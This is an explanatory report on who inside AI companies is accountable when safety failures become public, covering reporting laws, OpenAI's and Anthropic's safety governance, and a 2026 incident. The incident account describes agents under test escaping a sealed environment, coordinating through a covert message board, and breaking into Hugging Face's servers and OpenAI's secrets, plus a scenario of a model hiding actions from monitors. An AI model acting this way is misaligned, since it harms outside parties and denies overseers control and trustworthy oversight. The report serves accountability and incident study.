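# Responsibility and accountability of corporate AI safety roles when internal failures become public

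## Safety roles, incidents and disclosure duties

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to assess and limit the dangers of those systems. In this report, a safety lead is anyone whose job includes this work, from a head of safety to a member of a review committee. Most of the work is not public, but when people learn that a test ran out of control or a safeguard failed, they ask what the safety lead did, whom the company told and who is accountable for the result.

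The law on these questions is new. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and in 2025 California passed a reporting law for frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. A large test of such rules came in 2026, when models under evaluation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By November, those looking into the incident included a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

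### The engineer on call

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer is on call for the night. An alarm indicates that a model being tested for hacking skills is sending traffic out of an environment that should be sealed. The engineer cannot tell whether the alarm is faulty, the traffic is harmless, or the model is attacking a stranger's computers. Stopping the test will waste expensive computing time and annoy the team that runs it. The engineer must decide whether to stop it and whom to wake.

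On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) moving around the company's network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

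Ordinary speech would call the engineer "responsible" for whatever happens next, and that word covers four separate things.

In the narrow sense, people are responsible for the tasks they are assigned. An engineer assigned to watch the alarms overnight who sleeps through them has failed at that task, even if the model did nothing wrong.

Authority is the power to decide, and an engineer whose job is to notice problems may not have the authority to stop them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that companies should name the person who can stop a system, rather than someone who can only recommend stopping it or ask for a delay. They also distinguish technical control, which means the system can be stopped, from institutional control, which means an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to order the stop. Their model is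 the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to halt the factory without being punished.

After the break-in, OpenAI moved some way towards that model. Its technical report on the incident describes a procedure in which the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, so an engineer needs a reason to leave the test running. OpenAI also promised to clarify its decision rights, the rules on who may pause a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart, presumably because they were unclear during the incident.

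*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's article about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a manager for an engineer, or the Senate for a chief executive. Most of this happens after the event, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out, so it depends heavily on what people wrote down at the time.

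A written record is not enough for accountability. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the duty to explain "answerability", and count it as accountability only where the explanation can lead to a consequence such as a correction or a sanction. They add that, in fairness, reviewers should judge a decision by what the person knew and not by the outcome. An engineer who checked the traffic, noted the remaining doubt and gave a reason for continuing would then have a defence even if harm followed, but one who ignored the alarm would not. Without this rule, safety staff could best protect their careers by stopping every test, much as a surgeon can keep the death rate down by refusing very sick patients.

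The definition also shows why blaming a "rogue" model is wrong, since a model cannot appear before a forum and justify itself. Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect how managers designed and ran the test risk building the company's defence for it. Investigators still need to know what the model did, because otherwise they cannot tell which human decision mattered.

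Legal liability, the narrowest of the four, exists where a court or regulator can impose a fine, damages or a criminal penalty. The engineer may lose the job over a bad decision without having broken any law. A company may also owe a fine even though every employee acted reasonably.

### Where the duties come from

A safety lead's most immediate duties come from the employment contract and company policy: the job description, the on-call rota, and the procedure for passing warnings up to someone with the authority to act on them. The employer enforces these duties through discipline or dismissal, but they are often vague where the safety lead needs them to be clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scored review of company policies, found that only Microsoft explicitly named owners for its risks. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer but had not specified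 whether the officer owned the company's AI risks or only advised on them. Someone in that post could reasonably be unsure whether a given decision was theirs to make.

Public promises also create duties. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They write that most such risk management is voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of it into law. The company makes the promise, but an employee, usually the safety lead, has to keep it. Outsiders can also check the company's conduct against the framework afterwards.

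Some safety leads have legal duties as company officers, the senior executives who run a business. Company law requires officers to act with care and loyalty towards the company. These duties clearly apply to a chief executive and may apply to a head of safety, but they don't apply to the engineer on call. Because officers owe them to the company itself, the duties offer little direct help to an outsider whose computers were attacked by the company's model.

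Most AI reporting laws bind the company rather than a named person, so an engineer normally has no personal duty under them to contact the regulator. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires both providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents, but for the general-purpose models that pose the widest risks, it requires only the provider, the company that supplies the model, to do so. California's law likewise applies to the frontier developer.

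The law requires the company to report incidents, and the company must assign that task to someone. That person's duty to report then comes from their contract and company policy, like the rest of their job. If the report is never filed, the regulator pursues the company, and the employee answers to the employer. This arrangement works badly when the employer prefers not to report. A safety lead in that position may become a whistleblower (a worker who reports danger or lawbreaking inside the company or to an authority) and would then depend on whatever protection the law gives whistleblowers.

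### Incident and near miss

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or a safeguard around it, failed and caused harm or could have. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but didn't. For example, if an engineer stops a test before its traffic reaches anyone else's machine, that is a near miss.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of "incident" in circulation and finds that they split over whether harm must have occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, counts only events that lead to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.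 Legislators have mostly sided with the OECD, but instead of defining "incident" itself, they define only the narrower class that a company must report, called a "serious incident" in the EU and a "critical safety incident" in California and New York.

Because of this choice, most laws don't cover the event if an engineer responds quickly to a faulty test environment. If a colleague responds more slowly to the same fault, the company may have to report the event, even though a regulator would learn the same thing from both.

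In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) set out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, applied them to ten real and structured cases, and compared the results with existing law. Under both the EU's Act and California's, most reporting duties begin only after harm occurs. Yet a developer often sees the dangerous event but not the harm, which happens on someone else's premises. The only Californian trigger they found that doesn't require confirmed harm applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. Other fields act sooner. Aviation authorities investigate near misses under a no-blame principle, and under World Health Organization rules, countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

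The argument against collecting near misses is that there would be too many reports to handle. Sidhu and colleagues accept that a wider duty means more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports, especially if they must do so by hand. Supporters reply that failures that look trivial individually can be severe in total. Nobody has settled this with data, and doing so would be hard because there is no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

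It is also unclear how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems when an incident begins and ends, whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or several, and how to treat harm from one model spread over many people. An "end date" on a form could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Some harms are ongoing conditions with no start date. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's own estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They suggest handling this as banks handle fraud losses, by agreeing on a normal level and escalating when the rate departs from it. This seems sensible, but companies would first need to measure the same thing in the same way, and at present they do not.

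### Who needs to hear

"Reporting" an incident can mean telling any of five audiences, and telling one of them rarely discharges the duty to another.

Managers should be told first, because they can act within the hour, and they need a quick account even if it is incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of eleven developers and found an explicit channel for escalation or whistleblowing in four, those of Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI. Five did not mention one, although those developers' internal practice may be better. Such channels matter even where automatic monitoring is good. A study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of them.

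A board of directors needs a less urgent report that covers what happened, what management did about it, and whether it has happened before. The board can overrule or replace the managers, but it gets most of its information from them, which is a problem when the managers' own decision is in question.

Affected parties need to know about an incident so that they can protect themselves, for example by changing passwords or shutting down a server. Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the attack to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were behind it. OpenAI says it found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face published news of the break-in. A company cannot warn victims about an incident it has not yet understood, so a duty to tell them does little to protect them without a duty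 to investigate alarms.

Authorities can compel answers and, in principle, compare one company's failures with another's. The public usually finds out last and gets the least detail. In the Hugging Face case, however, the public learned of the attack from the victim before the company responsible had recognised its part in it. A blog post still does not count as a statutory report, and a confidential filing with a regulator does not warn people whose passwords have been compromised.

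### How common reporting duties are

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest count. It covers laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills up to 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Japan. It excludes China and the United States, including California's law.

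The team holds 105 records on the reporting of serious incidents. Of these, 27 are provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting. The other 78 are confirmed absences, meaning that a researcher completed a defined search and found no such provision. Because the records cover only twenty jurisdictions, this ratio is a poor measure of how many governments have acted. Half of the jurisdictions have written no reporting duty of their own. Eight have no duty of any kind (Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates), and France and Germany have only the duties in EU law.

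Most of the 27 provisions also lack at least one of the four parts that Schwab and colleagues say a working duty needs: a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Nineteen set no consequence, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Nine place the duty on the company that provides the model. Only three of those nine are binding and in force, all of them from the EU. The rest place the duty on banks, online platforms, public bodies and others who use or carry AI built by someone else, and who may know little about why it failed.

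No jurisdiction in the sample imposes a binding duty to report near misses. South Korea's guidance for the financial sector comes closest, since it asks firms to report when they fear that an incident may occur, but it is voluntary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a separate review of 24 countries that used different methods, similarly found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

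Whether missing penalties are a defect is debatable. Schwab and colleagues consider a duty without a consequence defective. India deliberately left penalties out of two of its documents, one of which urges a "tolerant, good-faith approach" so that financial firms disclose early. Aviation's no-blame investigations rest on similar reasoning, but aviation authorities can investigate without the airline's cooperation. A regulator that relies only on goodwill will get the least information from the companies with the most to hide.

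## How OpenAI and Anthropic assign responsibility for safety

Reporting laws bind the company, so whether a regulator hears of an incident depends on who inside the company has the authority to treat a warning as serious. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on this. At OpenAI, safety staff advise the chief executive, who makes the decision. At Anthropic, the holder of one safety post shares in the decision, and in a few cases people outside management get a vote. Both companies wrote their rules mainly for planned decisions, such as whether to release a model, and the rules cover unexpected incidents in much less detail.

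### OpenAI: advisers and a chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. It addresses only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, oversees the framework. Before a release, staff send the group a report on what the model can do and, if the model has reached a danger threshold, a second on the safeguards. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. It can decide a few matters itself, such as whether a doubtful case falls under the framework.

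Everything else goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. It may also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so a member who often advises against release depends on the person who received that advice for reappointment.

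The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Under a separate 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee itself can halt a release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not mention the head of Preparedness. When OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025, it described a senior role leading the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, includes the head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to that document. Neither framework gives the post any power to stop work. After an incident, the public might well look first to the head of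 Preparedness, although the post has less authority on paper than the committee.

The newer framework also covers incidents. Staff follow an internal response plan to assess a possible incident, contain it, look for its cause and determine whether the law requires a report. OpenAI names the legal entities responsible, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU's code, so a regulator can tell which company to pursue. It does not name the person who decides whether a report is required or the person who files it.

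### Anthropic: a shared decision and an outside trust

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer interprets the policy, approves relevant decisions on developing and releasing models, checks major contracts against it, and receives reports of violations.

The officer and the chief executive also approve the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it believes the benefits justify them. The two executives make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. This wording shows the officer's share in the decision more clearly than the wording that puzzled reviewers in 2025.

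Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two disagree. Since both must approve, either can presumably block approval. But the policy has no rule on who appoints or can dismiss the officer, and a veto would give the officer little power if the other party could replace them.

The board approves changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. The Trust appoints members of the board. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

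The board and the Trust both vote on a Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the dangers that competitors' models already pose. This check is sensible because a company racing its competitors can nearly always make that argument.

It is uncertain how strong the Trust would be in a serious dispute. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) noted that critics still question the Trust's structure. Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interpreted the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust through a special class of share and with the employees' support. On this reading, the Trust gains control only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thought the Trust looked like a good body for governance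 but not for AI safety.

The table lists the powers in the companies' published frameworks. "Not stated" means the frameworks do not give the power to that post or body. The post or body may still have it under internal rules, and a board can normally replace a chief executive under company law, regardless of the company's safety framework.

| Post or body | Recommend | Decide | Veto | Pause work | Receive reports of non-compliance | Notify outsiders |
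|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: head of Preparedness | Changes to the 2026 framework | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Yes, on safeguards and release | Only on scope and threat models | No | Can only recommend it | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI: chief executive or designee | Changes to the 2026 framework | Yes, all final decisions | Yes | Yes, as final decision-maker | Not stated | Not stated |
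| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Not stated | Not stated | The board may reverse decisions; the committee can halt a release under the California agreement | The board may order a new course | Can demand reports | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Policy changes | Yes, with the chief executive | Implied, but no rule for disagreement | Implied, with the chief executive | Yes | Not stated |
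| Anthropic: chief executive | Policy changes | Yes, with the officer | Implied, but no rule for disagreement | Implied, with the officer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: board | Not stated | Policy changes | Only where marginal risk is a major argument | Not stated | Quarterly summary; prompt notice of serious cases | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Consulted on policy changes | Approves outside reviewers | Only where marginal risk is a major argument | Not stated | Not stated | Can request a public outside review |

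The last column has the most gaps. Anthropic says it "may provide public notice" of a serious breach but does not say who decides. Neither company names the person who would notify a third party whose computers its model had attacked.

### One warning, two companies

Suppose an employee is reading the logs of an unreleased model that the company already uses for its own research. The employee notices that the model seems to be hiding some of its actions from the monitoring system. The employee's manager thinks the logs are faulty.

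At OpenAI, the employee can raise this as a possible safety incident. Staff then assess whether it is one and how severe it is. If they agree with the manager, the warning probably stops there. The employee could still use the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which is open to anyone who suspects a violation of the Preparedness Framework or worries about how the company applies it. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports, but the framework does not identify who does so.

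If the staff take the warning seriously, a response team can contain the problem. The protocol that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in speeds up this step for the most severe alerts. Getting the matter to the Safety Advisory Group is harder. The group's fast track is for rapidly developing risks of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and a model that conceals part of a research task falls well short of that. The framework also excludes agents used purely internally unless they substantially advance what AI can do.

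Even if the group hears of it and recommends restricting the model, the chief executive may refuse. The board could reverse the refusal, but the framework does not require leadership to send this particular decision to the board's committee. The committee may ask for reports, but it would first have to know there was a decision to ask about.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Policy has no procedure for the same employee to follow during a live incident, because the company deals with its legal duties in separate compliance documents. The policy does have a process for reporting non-compliance, anonymously if the employee prefers. The report can go to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If it concerns the officer's own conduct, the recipients must include a board member.

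However, this process is for breaches of the policy, and a misbehaving model is not in itself a breach. The employee would need to argue, for example, that the monitoring no longer matched the company's description of it in the last Risk Report. Anthropic has promised to follow such descriptions or report any departures from them. Staff who are unsure can first make an informal inquiry, an option Anthropic (2026) added to its reporting rules in February.

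Whoever investigates a report at Anthropic must then judge whether it is substantiated and whether it involves a material safety risk. If both are true, the company must promptly tell the board. Otherwise, the board learns of the report in a quarterly update, which may come too late to matter for a model in daily use. The Trust does not receive these notices and would have to learn of the matter from its regular briefings. OpenAI's framework sets no such minimum for reporting to the board.

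The warning could also appear in a Risk Report, if the specialists who draft it think the behaviour is important enough. At least 200 employees receive the full text and might notice if the warning were missing. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared the full text with all staff who had regular clearance. It restricted access because some of the material had become too sensitive, which is a fair reason, but fewer employees can now catch an omission.

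Other large developers have published less about who holds which powers. Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind submits its plans for dangerous models to company councils for approval, but the framework lists several possible councils without specifying which one must approve them. Meta's 2025 framework leaves the release decision to a leadership team. xAI wrote in 2025 that it would designate owners for particular risks, and that in an emergency it might shut a system down and notify law enforcement, which goes further than the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks compared here. None of the three companies describes a safety role with clear authority to overrule the chief executive.

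### Rules that the companies can rewrite

A safety lead who wants to stop something is in a stronger position if they can point to a written rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened some of these rules since the start of 2025.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its Preparedness Framework, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and required society-wide remedies. A year later, OpenAI included the subject as "harmful manipulation" in the framework it wrote to satisfy regulators, and described its approach as exploratory.

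The same revision lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic would need its board's explicit approval for a Risk Report that relied heavily on a similar argument, but OpenAI does not need such approval to lower its safeguards.

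OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority, preferring to attack its own safeguards continuously to find weaknesses. This may well find more technical faults, but it gives managers no practice in deciding quickly, with poor information, whether to stop a valuable project.

OpenAI's framework is now stricter than Anthropic's on one point. If a model reaches the highest danger level, "Critical", OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It also expects to revise the framework before any model reaches that level.

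Anthropic used to have a broader commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but it was never quite absolute. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed for cases in which the company could not immediately put the required safeguards in place, and required the company to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. That same month, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its stricter security standard had to withstand, and put that standard into effect.

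Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the general commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model, one that could largely automate AI research, in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's own measures are not yet as good. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait if a less careful competitor is close behind, which is when people most often worry about a race.

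Anthropic (2026) justified the rewrite by arguing that the old thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not establish that they were dangerous, and longer studies finished only after newer models had arrived. It also argued that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to put some safeguards for later models in place, since the research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the future requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would have been worse. Its underlying argument is that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development.

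Critics object that Anthropic's staff had presented the old policy as a firm commitment that outsiders could hold the company to. People had joined Anthropic or defended it partly on that basis. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and the critics point out that Anthropic withdrew its promise as pausing was about to become expensive. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, credits the new policy with one benefit: Anthropic can use Risk Reports to declare that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high, even while it proceeds. Such a declaration is useful to the public, but it is an odd way to restrain the company that makes it.

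A technical decision about how to measure AI progress can determine whether any outsider checks Anthropic's work. A model that crosses the company's threshold for automated research counts as "highly capable", which triggers the commitments to delay and, if the public version of the Risk Report leaves out important information, a compulsory outside review. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross this threshold if overall AI progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

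Anthropic paused despite the weaker rule. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that only holds back a release can still use the model internally.

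Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such measures as voluntary first steps that the company hoped to formalise over time. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current. So the delay rested on the judgement of the people in charge, who could also decide to end it. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that investors do not always punish a pause.

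### Teams that close and people who leave

OpenAI's safety teams have not lasted long. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

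The Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI described its closure as routine reorganisation, gave its members other jobs, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The closure is weaker evidence of neglect than the end of Superalignment, because the team's main task was to explain and promote OpenAI's mission, not to judge whether a model was safe.

OpenAI has changed its head of Preparedness repeatedly. It moved the first, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, was running recruitment a year later. The company advertised the job in December 2025 and filled it in February 2026 with someone from Anthropic. The Safety Advisory Group can keep working during a vacancy because the Preparedness Framework gives the head no formal part in decisions. But somebody has to run the tests and write the reports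 the group reads, and a new head will not know firsthand why a predecessor accepted a particular risk.

Anthropic's equivalent post has been more stable. In October 2024 it passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. A co-founder is hard to push aside and can speak to the chief executive as an equal, which strengthens the post within the company. However, a co-founder also has a large stake in the company's success, which makes the post somewhat less independent.

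Two resignations in February 2026 attracted wide attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, was one of those who left. In an open letter, he warned that the world was in peril and described how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not identify a broken rule or a particular decision. The same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Her complaint was specific, but it was not about a failed safeguard. Nolan reported that by November several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and that some of them argued it was pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors.

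A resignation shows that someone with inside knowledge no longer wanted to stay, and sometimes that they gave up a lot of money to leave, but it does not show that the company broke its policy. People also leave because they are tired, disagree about strategy, or have an offer from a competitor, and satisfied employees rarely publish their reasons for staying. A departure is much stronger evidence when the person names a decision, a date and a warning that managers rejected, because others can then check the account against the records. Similarly, a safety lead's decision to stay does not show that they endorse the company's conduct.

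The damage from turnover is clearest after an incident. Investigators may find that the person who accepted a risk has left, that the team that warned about it no longer exists, and that the person now in the post knows about the decision only from written records. Former employees can still give evidence, but they no longer have access to the company's records and cannot fix what went wrong.

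## OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had already seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July warning did not know about a problem that other employees had already noticed twice.

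Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. In it, OpenAI recorded the times of many of the models' actions to the minute, but it identified its own people only as "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders", and gave almost none of their reasons.

### Three warnings

That spring, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran many copies at once as agents, and in much of this work the agents should have had no internet access and no contact with one another. On 12 May, an agent left a note on a shared internal server asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet.

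Around that date, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told, or whether it had the authority to stop the training. The Next Web concluded from the dates that OpenAI knew about the problem in late May, which is fair to say of the company but doesn't establish who in it was at fault. The fault would lie with a manager if the team told one who did nothing, or with the people who designed OpenAI's reporting channels if the team had nobody obvious to tell.

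The team may have seen only part of the problem. Investigators later found that agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, during research that OpenAI has not been able to connect to the July break-in. OpenAI has published nothing to indicate that anyone there knew about the account use at the time.

On-call staff received the alert on 27 June. They correctly traced the suspicious traffic to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also worked out that the agents taking the test were using the shared server as a message board and as a base for moving around the network. They still advised that the test did not need to stop.

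It is unclear whether they could have stopped it themselves or were advising someone who could. They also seem to have missed how far the agents had got. Agents had taken administrator control of the shared server the day before, and OpenAI mentions staff finding evidence of this only in its account of 5 July.

The volume of the agents' activity caused the server to fail late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders noticed the intrusion and opened a security incident. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. A replacement was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software.

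This quick response dealt with only part of the problem. OpenAI found that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. They therefore treated the incident as a compromised server. Engineers can fix a compromised server by rebuilding it, but agents that have learned to contact each other and pass on what they find can do the same on the new server. OpenAI later discovered that its training had reinforced this behaviour.

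The leaders' ignorance is hard to understand, because on-call staff had identified the message board only eight days earlier. OpenAI has not said whether nobody connected the two cases or somebody did and thought the message board too minor to mention. It describes its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee only as reviewers of the later investigation and repairs, so the public does not know whether either heard about the earlier warnings.

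OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that OpenAI approved the restart but does not identify who approved it or on what conditions. Researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents. The earliest run in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet roughly three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

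Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed. The company had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct but did not run them on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### From the break-in to the public announcement

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR searched the agents' records for attempts to alert a human and found none, though it found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it.

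A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know which one. The shutdown was probably not a deliberate response to the attack, since OpenAI did not link its models to the attack for another eight days. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Three days later, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The company did not know which model was involved. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

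OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents that appeared to run on software built for security research. OpenAI was running a security test with a very large number of agents, and some of its employees knew that such agents had escaped before. Someone who knew all of this would have had good reason to check OpenAI's own tests that day. The tests continued until 19 July.

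At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. Staff eventually traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents gained access to 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation and had also found the account holding the files. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's own models were probably involved, and published the news on 21 July.

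Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted much more forcefully. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work using the family of research models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped training the main model. It then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that at least a week had passed between the first bad behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible. The dates OpenAI published in August make the gap about eight weeks, counting from the internal team's observation in late May.

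### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI (2026) gave the first public account on 21 July, admitting that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The company said it had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. It named one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described the other as a more capable "pre-release model". It said that its own security team had discovered the activity, and it did not mention any earlier warning.

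Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that earlier the same week, OpenAI had publicly described this unreleased model escaping from other test environments, without saying when the escapes happened. Some employees therefore considered the escapes important enough to publish, apparently before the company had connected them to the attack on Hugging Face.

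The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. At a press event two days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident because the investigation was continuing. The next day, the company promised a technical report but gave no date for it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

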